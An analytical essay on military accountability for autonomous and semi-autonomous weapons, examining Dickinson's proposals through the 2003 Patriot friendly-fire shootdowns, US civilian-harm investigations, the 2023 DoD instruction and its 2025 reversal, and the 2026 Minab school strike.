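On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. Both airmen, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, died. The Patriot system had misclassified their aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars such as the Patriot's. The separate system that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves had also failed. The Patriot was in a mode that required human approval to fire, and the operator accepted the classification.

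Central Command investigated for more than a year. It concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and in line with existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The investigators found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline. The Royal Air Force held its own board of inquiry. A press report in the AI Incident Database on the board's findings describes the Patriot crew as inexperienced and quotes a senior British defence source who blamed "human intervention and technical failure."

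On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lt. Nathan White. In Scharre's account, which Dickinson follows, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operators, not realising this, readied the battery in case they needed to fire. But it was in automatic mode, so it fired without further approval. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile. Both accounts can be true, since operators who believed in the missile had good reason to get ready to fire. But the Post's account makes the death look like a mistake by the crews, while Scharre's makes it look like a failure of the system around them.

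The Tornado inquiry illustrates Dickinson's problem better than Kunduz does. If the crew followed the procedures and two allied airmen still died, something was wrong with the procedures, the equipment or the training, and punishing the crew would not have fixed it.

Dickinson credits later reforms to the Defense Science Board, a standing committee that advises the Defense Department. A board task force, made up mainly of civilian experts, reported on the Patriot's performance in January 2005 and recommended ways to reduce the risks. Dickinson writes that the report "prompted significant bureaucratic reforms," but she names none of them and cites no source for the claim. The reforms that can be documented came earlier. According to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, commanders responded to the shootdowns by barring Patriot crews from putting their launchers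 in fully automatic mode. They also told pilots to identify themselves with a more reliable signal, and the Army promised to fix the Patriots. These measures were sensible, and the ban on automatic mode addressed how Lt. White had died. But they were orders from commanders during the war, so they do not show that the task force's report changed anything.

In 2007 the Navy pilot's widow also sought accountability outside the military by suing Raytheon, which makes the Patriot, for negligence, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Friendly fire still deadly in today's wars* (2007). An inquiry can clear a crew without deciding whether the manufacturer was negligent.

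### The Edgington inquiry

Dickinson also describes an investigation by Brig. Gen. David Edgington of the US Air Force as an inquiry into the Patriot incidents. By her account, Edgington concluded that the pilot of a fighter jet, who was "operating some aspects of the system," had bombed too hastily, but that nobody had acted criminally, negligently or recklessly. He recommended no discipline, and Central Command accepted his recommendation.

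This cannot be an accurate description of either shootdown. Soldiers on the ground operate the Patriot, which fires missiles into the air and does not drop bombs, and the pilots were the victims in both incidents. She cites James Dao's *New York Times* article of 15 April 2005, "A Trail of Pain from a Botched Attack in Iraq in 2003," whose title also sounds more like a bombing than two shootdowns.

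Edgington was probably investigating an airstrike from the same weeks. Macintyre (2003), in *US soldier killed, several missing in 'friendly fire' attack by warplane*, reported that Central Command was investigating whether an F-15E fighter-bomber had attacked coalition ground forces. The Los Angeles Times (2003) describes what appears to be the same incident, near Baghdad airport, and identifies the victims as three American soldiers manning a rocket launcher. A pilot's hasty decision to bomb fits that case well. Another possibility is an incident mentioned in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), in which an American jet fired on a Patriot's radar. That would explain the confusion with the Patriot, but the pilot would have been firing at the Patriot rather than operating it.

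The mistake leaves the chapter without its only detailed account of how a military investigator judged an individual in a case involving a semi-autonomous weapon. The loss is not serious, because the Tornado investigation can take its place. That investigation did concern a Patriot, and it also ended without discipline or a finding of negligence. It suits the argument better, since the investigators found that the crew had followed the rules, whereas Edgington found that a pilot had made a hasty decision.

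### Accidents that break no law of war

A larger difficulty with the Patriot cases is that friendly fire, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces, is usually not a breach of the law of armed conflict. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions protect civilians, and no general rule makes it unlawful to hit one's own side by accident. The duty to report in the US directive covers possible violations of that law, so the shootdowns would not normally have started the process.

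The military investigated both friendly fire incidents. Burnham reports in *Friendly fire incidents will be investigated* that the commander of the coalition's air forces was answering questions about friendly fire on 5 April 2003, three days after Lt. White's death. Discipline does not always depend on a breach of the law of armed conflict. The Air Force could punish Maj. Schmidt for dereliction of duty, which is an offence in its own right under US military law.

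Dickinson recognises that some failures of autonomous weapons will fall outside the law of armed conflict, and the new directive she proposes would clarify which ones. But most of the procedures she describes start from a suspected violation, which could be a weakness even when civilians die. After the bus strike, a commander who believed everyone had been careful might conclude that there was no possible violation to report. The munition's error might then go unexamined, and other units might keep using the same software.

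Under the Canadian rule on accidents, a death or serious injury can be enough to justify a board of inquiry, even if no one suspects a breach of the law. A US directive on autonomous weapons could likewise require an investigation whenever such a weapon kills or seriously injures someone its operators did not mean to attack. Investigators would find out what happened and then decide whether anyone had broken the law.

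## Scholarly reception and the record of military investigations

Dickinson's chapter has received little detailed criticism in print and, it seems, no published review. The fullest response is in Drake's *Evaluating Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a note she wrote as a student at Columbia Law School and published in the *Columbia Human Rights Law Review* in 2021. Drake considers three ways to close the accountability gap without ordinary criminal trials (war torts, administrative accountability and military justice) and calls them all flawed.

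Drake wants lawyers to weigh a weapon's military value against the difficulty of holding anyone responsible when it fails, much as they judge an attack under the principle of proportionality. That difficulty grows as the weapon becomes more autonomous and more people influence what it does. Since nobody can yet say when it outweighs the military value, she would withdraw semi-autonomous weapons, including the Patriot and many others, and stop work on fully autonomous ones until somebody redesigns either the weapons or the law. Her conclusion depends on administrative accountability counting for little, because the more it counts, the less accountability a military loses by using such weapons.

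Drake gives administrative accountability only a paragraph. One of her objections is that it is forward-looking and does not hold individuals properly accountable for harm already done. This is hard to reconcile with her own list of administrative measures, which includes demotion, firing and financial penalties. It also fits badly with Kunduz, where, she writes, so many people made mistakes that a criminal court could hold none of them accountable. The military still disciplined sixteen of them. Drake may think the penalties were too light to be just, and many people would agree. Dickinson replies to critics of this kind that loss of command is a serious penalty and that press reports on Kunduz ignored the reforms that followed. Data cannot settle their disagreement about how much a reform is worth to people who want someone punished.

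### Two more lessons from the Patriot

Drake also objects that the military investigates itself and tells outsiders little. She cites an earlier Patriot failure, in February 1991, when a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The system's tracking error grew the longer it ran. Israeli forces had given the US Army data on the problem two weeks before, but Army officials assumed that nobody ran a Patriot continuously for eight hours or more, and the Dhahran battery had been running for over 100 hours. Senior officials called the failure an "anomaly" and blamed the software, and the families could not find out more.

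No court was likely to convict anyone for that failure, so administrative accountability should suit this kind of case. But the Army could either blame a computer or explain how its own people had handled a warning, and a closed inquiry made it easier to blame the computer.

Drake also describes what happened between the two shootdowns of 2003, drawing on a 2018 book by Scharre. After the first, the Army quickly and sensibly ordered crews to keep the Patriot in manual mode for anti-radiation missiles. The order did not cover ballistic missiles, which the system falsely reported eleven days later, so the battery that killed Lt. White was still in automatic mode.

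Drake relies too much on the chapter when she cites Dickinson for the finding that nobody involved in the Patriot shootdowns had acted criminally, negligently or recklessly. That finding comes from the chapter's mistaken account of the Edgington inquiry, so the mistake now appears in the wider literature. The claim still needs a source in the case of the Navy jet.

### The limits Dickinson concedes

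Dickinson concedes much of what Drake says about secrecy. She acknowledges the confusing number of procedures, and in her conclusion she also accepts that officials have wide discretion over whether to start an inquiry, whom to discipline and what to reform, and that they may lack independence and may work in secret.

Lawyers disagree about how independent the law requires military investigations to be. Schmitt, whose survey of military procedures Dickinson uses, thinks that investigations inside the chain of command can be independent if nobody interferes with them improperly. For the opposing view, that some cases may need investigators from outside the chain of command, Dickinson cites, among other sources, a UN committee of experts that examined Israeli and Palestinian investigations in 2010. Both views concern suspected war crimes, and the law is even less clear about lesser breaches.

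Dickinson does not discuss a further problem, which is fairness. In her abstract she suggests that administrative procedures could lead to sanctions against people who were not "even negligent" under tort law. Suppose the commander in the bus case had read the test results, checked the road and launched the munition exactly as the manual required. Taking away the commander's rank would teach other officers nothing, since they should have done the same, and it might benefit whoever had approved a faulty munition. Retraining or reassignment is easier to defend, though a reassignment that ends a career is effectively a punishment. The US rules that Dickinson lists are stricter than her abstract on financial liability, which they allow only for negligence or misconduct. A new directive could apply the same condition to every measure meant as a punishment, and respond to blameless cases with compensation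 and reform.

So far the US military has erred toward leniency. Capt. Bill Urban, a spokesman for Central Command, told the *New York Times* in 2021 that an honest mistake on a properly prepared strike "is not, in and of itself, a cause for disciplinary actions." That principle is fair, but applying it fairly depends on how carefully the military determines which mistakes were honest.

### What the files contain

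Kunduz was an unusual case, with a large team of investigators and worldwide press attention. Two studies give a better idea of ordinary cases.

For *In Search of Answers*, researchers from the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute analysed 228 US investigations into reported civilian harm in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2002 and 2015, and interviewed current and former officers, officials and outside experts. According to Just Security's *Why the US Military Needs to Rethink How It Investigates Civilian Harm*, military investigators had spoken to civilian witnesses in only 21.5 per cent of the incidents and visited the site in 16 per cent. Some gathered evidence in other ways, such as by asking local partners to take photographs. But they rarely explained why they had not done more, and their commanders and legal reviewers accepted the conclusions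 anyway.

A thorough inspection of the site of a strike can change an investigation's findings. After an American-led airstrike killed more than 100 civilians in the al-Jadida neighbourhood of Mosul, the military sent 12 investigators, who spent several weeks on the case. They found that dozens of people had been sheltering in the building's basement. Neither the Americans nor their Iraqi partners had known this before the strike, and military records alone could not have shown it.

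The other study, Khan (2021), is a work of journalism published in the *New York Times*. Khan used freedom of information requests and lawsuits to obtain 1,311 of at least 2,866 "credibility assessments" of airstrikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. In these early reviews, staff decide whether a strike more likely than not harmed civilians. Staff had judged 216 of the reports credible. The newspaper also sent reporters to almost 100 of the strike sites.

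The files contained no finding of wrongdoing and no disciplinary action. Officials had recommended a full investigation in fewer than 12 per cent of the credible cases, and had interviewed survivors or witnesses in two cases. Fewer than a dozen cases led to condolence payments. The command that had approved a strike often assessed it as well. Staff dismissed some reports because a few seconds of video showed no bodies in the rubble.

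A credibility assessment is not an AR 15-6 investigation, and any later discipline could have been recorded in other files. Khan also had less than half of the assessments. Even so, if discipline had been at all common, the 216 credible cases should have contained some sign of it. The military found no wrongdoing in one of the strikes, which killed more than 120 villagers in the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar in 2016, about three times as many people as died at Kunduz.

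The lack of reform matters more to Dickinson's argument than the lack of discipline, because she expects administrative accountability to be most effective at producing reform. In more than half of the credible cases, one or two civilians died because they entered the target area after the weapon had been fired. Officials tended to treat each death as an unavoidable accident, but together the deaths formed a pattern, and a wider camera view or a second drone might have prevented many of them. Military officials admitted to the newspaper that they had not analysed the assessments as a group. Lawrence Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser who tried to do so for an official study in 2018, said almost all his findings had disappeared from the final report.

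The same habit of examining strikes one at a time would be worse with autonomous weapons. A pilot's misjudgement affects only that pilot's strikes, but a software flaw can lead every munition that shares it to mistake a bus for a troop carrier. An investigator who sees only one strike may blame the error on bad luck, so somebody has to compare the cases.

### A reform and its reversal

The Pentagon eventually responded with a programme called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response, launched in 2022. In December 2023 it issued an instruction, DoDI 3000.17, with standard procedures for the whole department. *Towards Accountability* (2024), an article in a law journal at the University of California, Davis, traces this response to the work of journalists and non-governmental organisations.

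The instruction answers one objection to the procedures Dickinson describes, which is that they mostly start from a suspected breach of the law. Under the instruction, civilian harm is enough to require an assessment. After the strike on the bus, the command would have to assess whether its munition had killed civilians and record the cause, even if everyone thought the crew had done nothing wrong. The military had often looked into such cases before, but unevenly, and the instruction made doing so a rule. Mahanty, of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, writes of thousands of assessments and non-criminal investigations since 2001, many of them into deaths that may have involved no violation. The instruction does not cover friendly fire, however, so it would not have applied to the Patriot shootdowns.

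It also provides some of the independence Dickinson wants, because the unit that assesses a strike must not have taken part in it. But the commander can choose a subordinate unit to do the assessment, and can send the report back with "additional guidance" instead of approving it. Fidell's complaint about Kunduz, that too much depended on one commander, would still apply.

Dickinson is hopeful about programmes like this one. She writes that a bureaucracy is not monolithic, and that creating procedures can also create a group of experts inside the government who believe in the rules and spread a culture of compliance. Later events are a good test of this argument. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. It also fired inspectors general, who are among the officials Dickinson expects to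 investigate incidents. According to Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, the Pentagon cut key civilian protection staff, scrapped a database of records and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work.

Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ended the programme against the advice of senior officers. This partly supports Dickinson, because it shows that the idea had defenders in the military after only three years. Criticism since then may lead to a partial restoration, but a system of accountability that one secretary can close is a weak substitute for a court.

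### The 2025 figures

The procedures still exist on paper. In August 2026, the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department) published its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, which describes the 2023 instruction as if it were in normal use. Congress requires such a report every year, and most armed forces disclose less.

The department concluded that US forces killed 153 civilians and injured 243 in 2025, all in three airstrikes on Yemen in April. The deadliest hit the port of Ras Isa and killed 80. In each case the department judged that it had plenty of reliable information, though nobody had interviewed a witness or visited the site, because the area was "contested." That is a good reason for not sending a team to Yemen but a weaker one for speaking to nobody, since investigators in earlier wars sometimes asked witnesses to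 meet them elsewhere. The department decided against condolence payments in all three cases without giving a reason, and did not mention discipline or any change of procedure.

The report also gives inconsistent figures for the strike near Saada. A table lists 68 killed and 47 injured, but the text below it reverses the two numbers. The total of 153 deaths is correct only if the table is. The reversal may be a typing error, but it changes the death count by 21 in a document for Congress.

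The count also depends on who qualifies as a civilian. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that the count includes no deaths from the American airstrikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, where the department found no civilian casualties. If officials do not classify the dead as civilians, the procedure for civilian harm does not cover their deaths.

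The report contains some better examples. After civil society organisations submitted new information, US Africa Command reopened its assessment of a 2018 airstrike in Somalia, re-examined the footage with new methods, interviewed more people and acknowledged the death of a teenage boy. For a 2018 operation at Al Baghdadi in Iraq, investigators visited the site, interviewed witnesses and concluded that the operation had killed eight civilians. Families waited years for both results, but the cases show that the system can correct itself when outsiders keep pressing and officials are willing to look again.

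### The school in Minab

The most important current test is the attack on a girls' primary school in Minab, southeastern Iran, on 28 February 2026. Frankel (2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the American and Israeli war against Iran in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members who had taken part in the attack, according to CNN reporting cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress called for the results in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon still had not published them by mid-October. Common Dreams, a left-wing outlet strongly critical of the war, reported in *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*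 (2026) that the Pentagon meant to wait until after the November elections.

The delay in releasing the Minab findings proves little by itself, since the Kunduz report also took almost seven months to appear. But less than eight weeks after the Kunduz strike, the general in command publicly blamed human error and described the main mistakes. If officials did hold back the Minab findings because of an election, they used the discretion that Dickinson worries about. Even a thorough investigation can fail to produce accountability if the people who ordered it decide when, or whether, anyone else may read it.

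### What became of the proposals

Dickinson's main proposal is a Defense Department directive on accountability for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It would explain which incidents fall under the law of armed conflict, when individuals should face sanctions and by what procedure, and when civilians rather than officers should draw lessons from an incident. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 does none of this. The department's instruction on civilian harm comes closer, but it applies to all weapons. As the department describes it, the instruction has no special steps for software, such as securing a munition's logs or alerting other units that use the same code.

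Dickinson also wants the armed services to harmonise their rules. They have done so for the first stage, the assessment of civilian harm, which every command is now supposed to carry out in the same way. If a commander then orders a full investigation, the Army, Navy and Air Force each still follow their own regulations. The United States moved towards her recommendations on independence and openness between 2022 and 2024 but has since moved away from them.

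Dickinson hoped that the Geneva talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could take up administrative accountability. When she wrote, the talks were largely deadlocked between supporters of a ban and states that preferred to work within existing law. She admitted that her idea suited the second group better, but thought governments could at least discuss how to build on their existing investigations. They now have a better opportunity to do so. In November 2026, The Science Diplomat reported that governments had agreed in Geneva to begin work on international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to produce a text, and states have not decided whether it will be binding.

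A duty to investigate would be a modest request in those talks. States could promise to preserve a weapon's data after it kills people its operators did not mean to attack, to have someone outside the unit examine the case, and to publish the main findings by a fixed date. Governments that reject a ban could accept these terms without giving up any weapons. The deadline would probably be the hardest term to agree on, and after Minab it seems the most important.
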